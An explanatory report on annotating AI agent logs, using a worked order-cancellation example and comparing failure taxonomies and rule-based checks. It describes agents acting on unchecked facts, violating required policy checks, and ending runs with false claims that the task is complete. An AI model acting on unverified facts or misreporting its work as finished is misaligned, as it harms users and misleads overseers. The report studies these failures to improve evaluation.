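# Annotating agent trajectories for unverified actions and premature termination

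## Agent logs, skipped checks and early stopping

Trajectory annotation means reading the log of an AI agent's run and labelling what went wrong and where. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as looking up records, running commands, editing files or sending messages, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Software called the harness supplies the model's prompts and tools and runs its actions. Most tests of agents check only the final result and return a pass or a fail, so annotators read the logs to find out whether the agent acted on something it had not checked or stopped before the job was done.

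### What a log holds and what it leaves out

A *step* is one turn of the agent: what it writes, the action it takes and the result it gets back. A *trajectory* is the log of one run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, formally defines a trajectory as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply, where each step is a triple of thought, tool call and observation. In this report, the final reply also counts as a step.

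Agent logs have to capture more than ordinary software logs, including exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents (*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents into inputs (the task, the tools, the stop conditions), execution (the loop of steps) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). The loop can end because the agent decides to stop, or because it hits a step limit, a timeout or a cap on cost.

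The largest gap in the record is the model's reasoning, the text that current models write to work through a problem before they act. Developers withhold most of it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, callers never receive the raw reasoning. At most they get a summary written by a different model, and newer models return an empty field by default. OpenAI's API does not expose reasoning tokens either. An annotator who sees an agent act therefore cannot tell whether it first considered whether it needed to check. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for qualifying business agents for deployment, concludes that a requirement on the process must rest on observable evidence such as tool calls, retrieved sources or changes of state. Here, too, an agent counts as having checked a fact only if the trajectory contains the check.

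An agent may not have seen the full result of a check in its log, because tools and harnesses truncate long output. In the forum thread *Terminal output truncated*, a user of the coding tool Cursor described having an agent review code changes by printing them to the terminal. After an update, a notice replaced roughly the first 85 kilobytes of the output. The log of such a run contains a review command and a result, but the model never saw the start of the changes. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) breaks this problem into three questions about agents that run simulations to answer numeric questions. Did any of the agent's own simulations print the needed value? If so, did the value reach the agent? If it did, did the agent answer with it? Accuracy is the product of the three rates plus the share of answers that were right although the agent never saw the value, which the researchers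 call unsupported. To answer the first question, they had to rebuild the agents' input files and rerun 11,007 simulator calls, because the stored text alone did not settle it.

Some runs leave no usable log. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on 240 command-line tasks with 21 combinations of model and harness, which should have produced 5,040 trajectories. Of these, 1,197, nearly a quarter, ended abnormally or never completed, mostly because of infrastructure and harness problems. The researchers excluded them as impossible to annotate, so their findings apply only to runs that completed normally.

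### An agent cancels some orders

Suppose a customer asks a service agent to cancel all their unshipped orders. The agent can look up a customer, list the customer's orders one page at a time, look up the shipping status of a single order, and cancel an order. The list shows only order numbers. The cancelling tool accepts any valid order number, even if the order has shipped.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
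| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Finds the customer | The customer's record |
| 2 | Lists the orders | Page 1 of 2: A, B and C |
| 3 | Looks up the status of A | Not shipped |
| 4 | Cancels A | Success |
| 5 | Looks up the status of B | Shipped |
| 6 | Cancels C | Success |
| 7 | Replies that it has cancelled all unshipped orders | The run ends |

Order C had not shipped, though the log doesn't show this, so cancelling it was what the customer wanted. The log also doesn't show a fourth order, D, which has not shipped either. It is on page 2, which the agent never opened.

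Like the cancelling tool above, some tools in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, carry out any well-formed request, even when the airline's written policy forbids it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in 78% of the failures on these tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error, so the logs of those runs look normal.

### Unverified actions

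An *unverified action* is an action whose correctness depends on a fact the agent could have checked but did not check before acting. Step 6 is an unverified action because cancelling C is correct only if C has not shipped, which the agent could have checked with one lookup but did not. The label applies even though the result was harmless, because it depends on what the agent had established by step 6.

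Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark around almost the same idea. For each action *a* that changes something outside the agent, they list R(*a*), the facts the agent must establish first. The action is supported if and only if the agent establishes all of them before *a*. Step 6 requires the agent to establish that C belongs to this customer and that C has not shipped. Step 2 establishes the first fact, but no step establishes the second, and a lookup of C after step 6 would come too late. The evidence must also concern the right item. If an agent must refund one charge and looks up another, Lin and colleagues do not count the lookup, even if both charges are for $49.99. Similarly, the status of A in step 3 does not support cancelling C.

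The words "could have checked" limit the definition to cases where the agent had a way to get the evidence. Lin and colleagues took 43 of their cases and made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents still went ahead in about half of the runs, and in 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the record. Those actions lacked support, but the agents had no way to get it. Their fault was going ahead without the record, which is different from failing to look for it.

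Most mistakes in a log are neither skipped checks nor early stopping. If the agent had looked up the right order and then typed the wrong number into the cancelling tool, that would be an ordinary slip. If it had seen in step 5 that B had shipped and cancelled B anyway, it would have made the check and then misread or ignored the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests agents on long company rulebooks, reports that agents frequently run a check that a rule requires and then act against its result. A reminder to check would not help in such cases.

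Zhao and colleagues made similar distinctions when they labelled the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs. In 30.7% the agent acted on an unverified assumption, and in another 3.7% it acted before basic verification. Both groups fit the definition of an unverified action. In 4.4% the agent misread output, and in 4.1% it disregarded evidence it had seen. The models date from 2025, so the shares may have changed, and the categories are less distinct than the percentages suggest. For example, one agent received the message "sudo: not found", meaning that a program was missing, and concluded that it lacked permission. The researchers use this case to illustrate an unverified assumption, but it could also be called misreading.

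Ignorance of the rules does not seem to explain most skipped checks. In tests by Lin and colleagues, three agents judged at least 95% of proposed actions correctly when they only had to choose whether to allow, block or defer them. When they had to investigate and act on the same cases themselves, they succeeded in at most 52%.

### Premature termination

*Premature termination* means ending the run while a stated requirement is still unmet. Step 7 is an example because the customer asked for all unshipped orders and order D is still open. A *completion claim* is the agent's statement that the task or part of it is done, and the reply is a false one.

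A run counts as prematurely terminated only if the agent ended it. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long patient-advocacy tasks, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent called its finish tool with required work still open. A run that reaches its action limit is also incomplete, but the agent didn't choose to stop. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots through code, separates attempts with no completion claim from attempts with a wrong one, because a budget limit can cut the agent off before it gives its verdict. A token limit can also cut off a single step. OpenAI's models then return a response marked incomplete, sometimes before producing any visible text. Annotators should check the recorded reason for stopping before attributing an early stop to the agent.

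*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clear case of early stopping. The model qwen3.7-max was given a complete research task and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it reported that it was ready for the next instruction.

Step 7 is harder because the reply reads as if the job were finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as a last output that fails the end conditions in the agent's instructions, and pairs it with the opposite fault, continuing after the final answer. Such a test, applied to the wording of the reply, would probably miss step 7. The log shows "page 1 of 2" and no request for page 2, so an annotator can see that the agent stopped without looking. Only the shop's database can show that D exists and that the requirement is therefore unmet. If page 2 had been empty,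 step 7 would not be a premature termination, but it would still be an unverified action, because the claim to have cancelled everything depends on a page the agent could have opened.

### Why a pass or a fail is not enough

An outcome score compares the final state of the environment with the state the task requires. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a flight booking, where the agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This guards well against false claims, and it would fail the order run because D is still open. The score would not show why the run failed, since a run that crashed after step 4 would also fail, and it would not reflect step 6. If page 2 had been empty, the run would have passed, since A and C are cancelled and B is untouched, even though the agent skipped both checks.

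Agents often skip required checks in tests. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses the term *near miss*, from earlier work by Rabinovich and colleagues, for a change the agent makes in a passing run without first reading a record that the policy requires it to read. For an agent without added safeguards, near misses made up 47.6% of the successful changes in passing retail runs and 25.4% in airline runs. Lin and colleagues tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the agent acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which it attempted a single action. In tasks where the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, the agents stopped too early in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs.

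Other figures are larger, but they cover more than skipped checks. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right final state, but 466 of those (80.1%) broke a required procedure on the way. These procedures include disclosures to the customer as well as checks, and 329 of the 466 rejections rested on a language model's judgement alone. That model matched an expert on 88% of a sample, but the same sample had been used to refine it. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the most common violation among τ²-bench runs with a perfect score was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which is against the protocol but usually harmless. Agents did arithmetic in their own text instead of calling the required calculator tool in only 11 instances.

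An annotator can also be too strict. Anthropic warns against grading an agent on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. If the list in step 2 had shown a shipping status beside each order number, the agent could have cancelled C without a separate lookup, and an annotator who required the lookup would have mislabelled the step. The label has to depend on whether the agent had the fact, however it got it. An error in a log also does not mean that the run failed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error.

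Annotation adds to the score the step at which each problem occurred and the type of problem. The order run's score is "fail", and its annotations are "unverified action at step 6, harmless" and "premature termination at step 7, order D still open".

Such labels come from people, rules or judge models, which correspond to the human, code-based and model-based graders that Anthropic describes. A rule is a short program that runs over the log. For example, a rule could require that every cancellation follow a status result for the same order reading "not shipped". It would pass step 4 and flag step 6, using very little compute and giving the same answer every time. It would also wrongly flag the agent that read the status off the list, unless the rule's author had allowed for that case. People handle such cases best, but they are slow. Zhao and colleagues had more than 63,000 steps to label,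 so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and two people review each trajectory and decide every label. A judge model is a language model that reads a trajectory and labels it. It can handle free text such as the reply in step 7, but its answers can vary between runs, so researchers calibrate judge models against people or against experiments with planted faults. All three kinds of annotator can work from a shared list of named faults, such as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) that Berkeley researchers published in 2025.

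## Categories for skipped verification and early stopping

A failure taxonomy is a fixed list of named failure modes with definitions. Annotators use one to name faults consistently and count how often each occurs. Researchers who write new lists often borrow from MAST or compare theirs with it, but MAST has no mode that exactly matches an unverified action. Lists for single agents divide failures differently, and some use the same label for stopping too early and running too long. To interpret a count of "premature termination" or "no verification", a reader needs to know which list the annotators used and whether a run could receive more than one label.

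### Building MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several language-model agents with different roles divide a task and send each other messages. Seven such open-source systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, and there was no agreed list of the ways they fail. The researchers therefore used grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the data rather than from a hypothesis. They collected 150 trajectories from five of the systems, on programming and mathematics tasks. The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines, and the six experts who read them each spent over 20 hours on the work.

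The experts began with open coding. Whenever an agent did something wrong, they wrote a short description of it, called a code. They compared each new code with the existing ones, merged those that described the same behaviour, kept notes on how the rest were related, and gathered the results into a first set of failure modes. They stopped when they found no new modes in further logs.

The annotators then refined the list in three rounds. In each round, three annotators independently labelled five trajectories picked at random from the collection, discussed every disagreement, then reworded definitions and added, merged or deleted modes. The discussions alone took about ten hours. The annotators stopped when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged 0.88. This shows that people can apply the definitions consistently after discussing them, but not that the list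 is the right one, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. They concentrated on faults that a better-designed system could prevent, and gave less attention to limits of the models themselves, such as hallucination.

The 14 modes fall into three groups:

- System design issues (five modes): disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and being unaware of the termination conditions.
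- Inter-agent misalignment (six modes): resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- Task verification (three modes): premature termination, no or incomplete verification, and incorrect verification.

### Checking and stopping in MAST

Five of the modes bear on skipped checks and early stopping. The number before the point gives the group.

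| Mode | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise or understand the criteria that should end their interaction, so they may continue unnecessarily. |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent that faces unclear or incomplete data does not request more information, and may act wrongly as a result. |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The agents end a dialogue, interaction or task before they have exchanged all the necessary information or met the objectives, so the outcome may be incomplete or wrong. |
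| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The agents omit, wholly or in part, proper checking or confirmation of task outcomes or system outputs, so errors may spread undetected. |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | The agents fail to validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions adequately as they work, which may lead to errors or vulnerabilities. |

No mode clearly covers an unverified action, such as the agent cancelling order C in step 6 of the order run without looking up its status. Mode 3.2 has the most fitting name, but its definition concerns outcomes and outputs, which means work the agents have already done. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a chess program by ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company. Its agents made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but never tested the program against the rules of chess. Mode 3.3 sounds like a check that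 gave the wrong answer, but its definition also covers crucial information that nobody cross-checked along the way, which fits step 6 fairly well. Mode 2.2 may also apply, because the agent had incomplete data and acted on an assumption, but that depends on whether a database lookup counts as asking.

Even between agents, 2.2 is hard to separate from related categories. In one trajectory, an agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but did not tell the supervising agent, which did not ask and repeatedly failed to log in. The researchers labelled this as withholding information (2.4), but the supervisor's failure to ask would also fit 2.2.

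Mode 3.1 covers cutting short a single conversation in the middle of a run, as well as ending a run with a requirement unmet. Some early endings fall under other modes. In ChatDev, an agent playing the chief product officer ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues use this case to illustrate disobeying a role (1.2), because the product officer had no authority to close the discussion.

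The researchers checked whether the categories overlap by measuring how strongly their labels correlate. Correlations between the three groups ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, which the researchers take as evidence that the groups capture distinct aspects of failure. Correlations between individual modes reached 0.63 and were higher for modes with similar symptoms. They warn that an automatic annotator might confuse such modes even when their causes differ.

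Two labels may correlate because one fault causes the other, as when agents that never test their work also stop too soon, or because the annotator can't tell the two apart. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The low correlations between groups suggest that the groups are distinct, but they don't show whether annotators can separate modes 3.2 and 3.3, which are in the same group. Anyone counting skipped checks needs to make that distinction.

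### Nine modes for terminal agents

Several of MAST's modes need more than one agent. The researchers behind Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent does its work by typing commands into a terminal, adapted the list for a single agent. They dropped or merged modes until nine remained. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, set out the nine in a November 2026 study that compares three versions of Nemotron-3.5, an open-weight model from NVIDIA:

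- Execution: the agent disobeys the specification, repeats a step, or is unaware of termination.
- Coherence: it types commands that don't match the analysis it has written, forgets what happened earlier in the run, or wanders off toward a different goal.
- Verification: it terminates prematurely, does no verification or verifies incorrectly, or verifies weakly.

The list omits five of MAST's modes: disobeying a role, resetting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent. The omissions make sense for an agent working alone at a terminal, with nobody to ask, but they also mean that guessing at an ambiguous instruction no longer has its own mode.

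The mode names kept from MAST changed meaning in the terminal version. In MAST, "unaware of termination conditions" describes an agent that runs too long. In the terminal version, it covers an agent that continues after it has succeeded or after the task has become hopeless, and also one that declares the task complete before it is. Premature termination remains a separate mode, for an agent that stops before meeting an explicit requirement. An agent that stops early and says it has finished fits both modes, which belong to different classes, execution and verification.

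Sandha and colleagues deal with this by adding a combined category, "premature completion", for runs with either label. They describe it as declaring the task complete while an explicit requirement is visibly unmet. Taken literally, the either-label rule would also include runs in which the agent continued after succeeding.

Early stopping can be recorded under either of two labels, so its rate is uncertain. Of the original model's 174 labelled runs, 14.4% were labelled "premature termination" and 19.0% "unaware of termination". The share that stopped too early could therefore be anywhere from 14.4% to 33.4%, depending on how many runs had both labels and how many of the "unaware" runs went on too long. Among failed runs alone, about a third of each model's trajectories counted as premature completion.

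The terminal version also regroups the verification modes. MAST puts "no" and "incomplete" verification in one mode and "incorrect" verification in another. The terminal version combines "no" with "incorrect" and adds a separate mode, weak verification, for checks that miss a stated requirement. ChatDev's chess program, which MAST labels 3.2 (no or incomplete verification), would probably count as weak verification in the terminal version. An agent that displays a file instead of running it has done no verification.

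Studies can use the same nine mode names but apply different rules. The Terminal-Bench researchers wrote separate instructions for each mode and applied them one mode at a time. Sandha and colleagues judged all nine modes in a single pass over each run and added written conventions for what counts as a repetition, when a check is weak, and how to treat a run that ran out of time.

Similar changes occur when MAST is applied in the other direction, to agents that work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its list of failure modes for such agents with MAST, mode by mode. Some modes occur in both settings, and some take a sharper form. Others change meaning, because an act can be faithful to the person one agent works for but a failure for the person another works for. Several are new, and three MAST modes, including step repetition, have no counterpart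 because they assume that the agents share one process.

### Root causes in AgentRx

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies runs by the reason they failed. Like the MAST team, Barke, Goyal and colleagues used grounded theory, but they aimed to assign each run one category, for the error that decided its outcome. Three annotators coded failed runs from three settings: τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop; Flash, a system that troubleshoots incidents in cloud services; and Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. They then fixed the definitions and applied them to 45 failed runs from earlier collections, including MAST's, to see whether the categories carried over.

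This produced nine categories. The table gives each one's share of the failed runs in percent.

| Category | What happened | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Earlier collections (45) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent had the right goal but skipped, reordered or added steps | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Invention of new information | It relied on something no input or tool result supported, or left out relevant information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
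| Invalid invocation | It made a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It drew a wrong conclusion from a result or considered only part of it | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the goal or a constraint | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information that it needed to complete the task | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
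| Intent not supported | No tool could do what the user asked | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or an access restriction blocked it | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure | A tool or service could not be reached | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

None of Barke and colleagues' nine categories is named for a skipped check. Their checklist has yes/no questions for each category, and skipped steps fall under adherence. One adherence question is whether the agent skipped an action, such as a tool call or a confirmation, that the policy or the correct solution required. Another is whether the agent already had all the information it needed at that step. For an unverified action, the answer to the second question is usually no, because the agent lacks the fact it should have checked.

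A skipped check could also fall under two other categories. Under-specified user intent includes cases where an agent lacked necessary information and went ahead without obtaining it. The checklist's examples are details a customer would supply, such as a date, an address or an account number, but the wording doesn't exclude a fact from a database. Invention of new information includes cases where an agent based an action on an assumption that nothing in the log supports. Together, the three categories account for 27% to 56% of the failed runs, depending on the setting, but it is unknown how many of those runs contain a skipped check. Zhao and colleagues could count such runs directly, because their list for coding agents has a category for acting on an unverified assumption.

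The adherence category covers both missed steps and over-execution, such as unnecessary tool calls, so an agent that checks too little can get the same label as one that checks too much.

Early stopping has no category either. The checklist includes "premature termination" under system failure, as a sign of a lost connection alongside timeouts and refused connections. There it means that the infrastructure cut something off, not that an agent decided to stop.

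Barke and colleagues found no MAST equivalent for the AgentRx categories invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. Their automatic labeller assigned one of these labels to 7.6% of 1,022 MAST trajectories. These categories indirectly help annotators of early stopping because they separate runs that the agent could not have finished from runs that it abandoned.

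Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) write in *AgentAtlas* that they adopt AgentRx's nine categories with minor changes of terminology, but the two lists differ in content. Theirs includes wrong tool selection, looping, recovery failure and contaminated memory, none of which is on Barke and colleagues' AgentRx list, and it has no category for system failures or under-specified requests. The two sets of results therefore can't be reliably compared by category.

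### Broad codes in Sentry and local codes in AdaMAST

Some researchers choose failure categories to suit the repair of agents. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs alongside an agent, detects when it is in trouble and supplies advice from earlier recoveries. The paper sorts failures into three kinds: invalid actions, failures of progress (repetition, stalled planning, over-exploration or "termination miscalibration"), and failures of reasoning (hallucination, drifting from the objective, or acting against the agent's own reasoning).

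Termination miscalibration covers both an agent that stops before it has met the objective and one that continues after the task is effectively complete. In the example playbook, from an online-shopping test, one lesson with this label is to buy as soon as an item meets the requirements, and another is not to stop merely because a good candidate has turned up. Sentry retrieves lessons by label, so an agent that stopped too early could receive advice meant for one that continues too long.

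For skipped checks, Sentry's list is more useful than AgentRx's. It separates over-exploration, where the agent keeps gathering information after it has enough, from acting on too little, which it counts as hallucination. Ji and colleagues define hallucination as introducing facts, assumptions, tool results or constraints that do not appear in the log. The lessons with that label could serve as a guide to unverified actions. One is not to infer a product's size or colour from its title when the page has not shown it, and another is not to conclude that no matching item exists after looking at one irrelevant page of results. But the same label covers an agent that makes up a tool result, which is a different fault from failing to check.

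Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of MAST's creators, have since argued in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that no fixed list can be adequate. In their procedure, AdaMAST, language models write a taxonomy for a single system from its logs. People don't write codes or label logs. They only set three headings, based on where a developer would have to intervene: the software around the agents, the role of one agent, or knowledge of the subject.

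The models first describe the domain, the agents' roles and recurring signals in the logs. They propose codes under each heading, then remove duplicates and codes without evidence. Across 203 taxonomies made this way, the median number of codes fell from 24 to 20 during the process. Four language models then label logs that were not used to write the codes, and the taxonomy is ready when their average kappa reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure. If kappa is lower, the models merge, add or relabel codes and try again.

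Cemri and colleagues point out that this test shows consistent use, not correctness. To test correctness, they used TRAIL, a collection of 117 agent logs labelled by four software engineers. With the same models and prompts, labels from the AdaMAST taxonomy agreed with the engineers' labels at a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for TRAIL's own list of 20 categories. This comparison also covers broad areas, so it is weaker evidence about individual codes.

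The resulting codes show how differently the two faults look from one domain to another:

- For terminal tasks, one code is premature termination, for a log that ends before the task is complete.
- For mathematics, the most frequent code is premature reasoning truncation. The solver halts a derivation halfway and gives an intermediate quantity as its final answer.
- For coding with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the codes include a plan that skips the verification loop and a verification that ignores import or syntax errors.

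The last two codes distinguish an agent that never planned a check from one that ran a check and ignored the result. MAST's 3.2 and 3.3 do not clearly separate these cases.

Such precision makes the categories harder to compare across domains. Across six domains, two taxonomies shared on average only 14% of the codes that appeared in either. Mapping all the codes onto a fixed set of general failures, such as looping, raised the overlap to 50%. The 14% figure may be low partly because each taxonomy is written from scratch and can give an old fault a new name. Either way, rates of skipped checks in different domains can't be compared until they are mapped to common definitions.

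A code can change again when researchers turn it into a test. To pick the best of several attempts at a task, Cemri and colleagues converted some codes into rules that are easy to compute, and for premature termination they used the length of the log. That rule would flag the research agent that stopped after four turns, but it would be unlikely to flag the order run, which looks like a normal conversation from start to finish.

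### The order run under three taxonomies

The written definitions give the following labels for the two faults in the order run, the unchecked cancellation and the early stop.

| Taxonomy | Step 6: cancels C unchecked | Step 7: stops with D open | What the labels lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine-mode terminal version of MAST | No or incorrect verification, on a broad reading | Premature termination and unaware of termination | Whether the missing check came before an action or after the work; one early stop has two names |
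| AgentRx | No label | Misinterpretation of tool output | The unchecked cancellation altogether, and the fact that the agent chose to stop |
| Sentry | Hallucination | Termination miscalibration | Whether the agent could have checked, and whether it stopped too early or too late |

The label for step 6 in the terminal version is the least certain. Sandha and colleagues' example of the mode is an agent that doesn't test its own work, and cancelling an order without a lookup is a different kind of omission. A strict annotator might leave step 6 unlabelled. For step 7, an annotator would need to know that D exists, since "visibly unmet" is hard to apply to an order that never appears in the log. In Sandha and colleagues' study, the judge model's input included which tests a failed run had failed, and that kind of information would settle the label for step 7.

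AgentRx gives one category to the whole run. The run failed because D stayed open after the agent treated a result marked "page 1 of 2" as the full list. This fits the checklist for misinterpretation, since the agent's reasoning left out a crucial part of the output. Step 6 would probably not appear even in a list of all the errors, because Barke and colleagues define a failure as a point where the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome, and cancelling C was progress. If the shop's policy had required a status check before every cancellation, step 6 would count as a violation, but still not as the cause.

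Sentry's labels come closest to separating the two faults, but both are too broad. A developer can't tell from "hallucination" that one lookup would have settled the question. "Termination miscalibration" would also apply if the agent had cancelled D and then kept opening empty pages.

Under MAST in its original form, step 6 could be labeled 3.2, 3.3 or 2.2, and step 7 would be labeled 3.1. It is the only one of the lists whose label for step 7 refers only to early stopping.

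### One label per run or several

The order run has two faults, and an annotator who may give only one label has to drop one of them. *CLI-Universe* (2026), a study of how to generate training tasks for terminal agents, uses a language model to assign each failed run the one of the nine terminal modes most responsible for the failure, so the shares add up to 100%. For its own 32-billion-parameter model, 44% of failures fell under execution, 27% under verification, and the remaining 29% under coherence. The strongest models failed mostly in verification, and weak verification alone accounted for 36% of Claude Opus's failures.

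Sandha and colleagues use the same nine modes and allow any number of labels per run. Of the original Nemotron model's runs, 51.1% had an execution mode, 57.5% a verification mode and 27.6% a coherence mode, for a total of 136%. The rates for the three verification modes add up to 71.3% rather than 57.5% because some runs had more than one of them.

The two sets of figures measure different things, although they use the same category names. The smaller model more often got stuck during execution, repeating the same operation. A run that loops may also have skipped checks, but it is labeled only as a loop. The 27% verification share in *CLI-Universe* therefore does not mean that the other 73% of runs contained proper checks. If developers fixed the looping, the share of verification failures would rise even if the model checked as often as before.

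Allowing several labels avoids that problem but raises the question of how much evidence justifies each one. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose digital agents, tells its judge model to include a category whenever the failure matches it partially or primarily, and to lean toward including. The judge can also write in a fault that is missing from the list, and did so in fewer than 0.5% of the runs. This low figure doesn't prove that the list is complete, because a judge told to accept partial matches will seldom need to write anything in.

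There is some evidence that a long list of codes encourages a model to find fault. In one AdaMAST experiment, a language model was given the taxonomy as background and had to predict whether a run had succeeded. When Cemri and colleagues made the model go through the codes one by one before deciding, its accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.24, because it tended to predict failure for runs that had succeeded.

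### Causes and observations

How many labels a run can have depends partly on what the labels are for. AgentRx's annotators first marked every error, including those from which the agent recovered, and then picked the *critical step*, the earliest error from which it did not recover. Only the critical step determines the run's category. The annotators marked 295 errors in the 44 Magentic-One runs, so labeling every error would produce nearly seven times as many labels as labeling only the critical step. They marked 52 errors in the 39 τ-bench runs, where the difference between the two methods is small.

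Counting all the errors would also distort the results. One Magentic-One run has 22 marked errors, and most of the first ten record the same failure by the browsing agent to get the information for the date in question. An agent that fails at one check and retries it many times would look far worse than one that skips the check and moves on.

Labels that record any observed behaviour also appear on successful runs. In the study by Sandha and colleagues, around half of each model's successful runs had a verification mode. The researchers interpret these labels as habits of the model, not explanations of its failures. They also labelled ten runs on tasks that neither the original nor the released model ever failed, and four had a verification mode. The AdaMAST results are similar. On 17 terminal tasks where an agent passed some of its five attempts and failed others, failing runs had a median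 of four codes and passing runs a median of three. Choosing the attempt with the fewest codes would have picked a successful one 67% of the time, against 58% for choosing at random. The codes help predict success, but a single code in a failed run is weak evidence of why the run failed.

This is a reason to label everything observed, including in passing runs, when studying how often agents skip checks. If page 2 of the order list had been empty, the run would have passed, and a scheme that labels only the causes of failure would not have recorded the skipped check. The single cause is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix first, provided the annotator identified it correctly. That is hard to get right, because the annotator has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

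How a run ended is easier to establish. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, first sorts failed runs by their ending, which requires no judgement about causes. In 41.7% the agent used up its interaction budget, and in the other 58.3% it declared the task complete although the final state failed the check. The ending does not show where a run first went wrong, so *DevicesWorld* then assigns each run a main type of failure. For runs that used up the budget, the types are failing to get the required information, failing to complete the operation on the target device, and failing to recover from an explicit error. The 58.3% is an upper limit on premature termination, because an agent can also falsely claim completion after attempting everything and getting one item wrong.

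Mazaheri and Mazaheri label the cause and consequence of an error separately. Each trajectory gets a main source of error, such as a wrong argument, a missed constraint or a misread observation, and an impact, such as a wrong final state, a privacy leak or no impact. The impact label would help with the order run, where step 6 would have no impact and step 7 a wrong final state. A harmless unverified action would then stay in the record without being blamed for the failure. The researchers have tried the scheme only on synthetic examples that a language model wrote and labelled and no human checked. Their sources of error also do not include a skipped check, so an annotator would have to call step 6 a missed constraint or mark it valid.

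## Finding skipped checks with rules, and marking the step

When an agent acts through a fixed set of tools, a short program can search its logs for the skipped checks that a taxonomy names. The annotator lists the actions that change something outside the agent, writes down which observations must come before each, and runs the program over every log. Anyone can trace how the program reached a label.

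### Required-order rules

For the shop's cancelling tool the list has two entries, that the order belongs to the customer and that it has not shipped. The second looks like this as pseudocode:

```
for each step i that calls cancel_order(x):
    found = results of order_status(x) at steps before i
    if found is empty:
        label step i "unverified action"
    else if the last result in found is "shipped":
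        label step i "acted against the evidence"
```

On the order run, the program skips steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 because none of them cancels anything. At step 4, x is A, and step 3 returned "not shipped", so the program adds no label. At step 6, x is C. The program only counts lookups of x, and the earlier lookups were of A and B, so "found" is empty and step 6 gets the label "unverified action". If the agent had cancelled B after step 5, the last branch would have applied, which distinguishes ignoring a lookup's result from skipping the lookup.

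Such rules are older than language models. In process conformance checking, analysts compare the event logs of a business with a model of how its work should proceed. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt the idea to agents. Their program treats each tool call as a record of the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run, and evaluates logical formulas over the sequence. In standard notation, the first half of the pseudocode is

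∀x: ¬cancel(x) **W** status(x)

where **W** ("weak until") means that no cancellation of x may occur before a status lookup of x. A run with neither satisfies the rule.

The same language can express grounding, the requirement that every identifier in the final answer appear in some tool result. A grounding rule applied to the cancelling tool's arguments would accept C, because its number is in the list from step 2. It would catch an invented order number but not a missing status check.

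Elkoussy and Perez combine the results into a compliance score, which is one minus the weight of the violated rules divided by the weight of all the rules. Suppose an annotator gives equal weight to three rules: check ownership, check status, and read every page of the list. The order run violates the last two and scores one third. The score depends heavily on the weights. Elkoussy and Perez give exact arguments a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong. The list of violated rules is more useful than the score for finding skipped checks.

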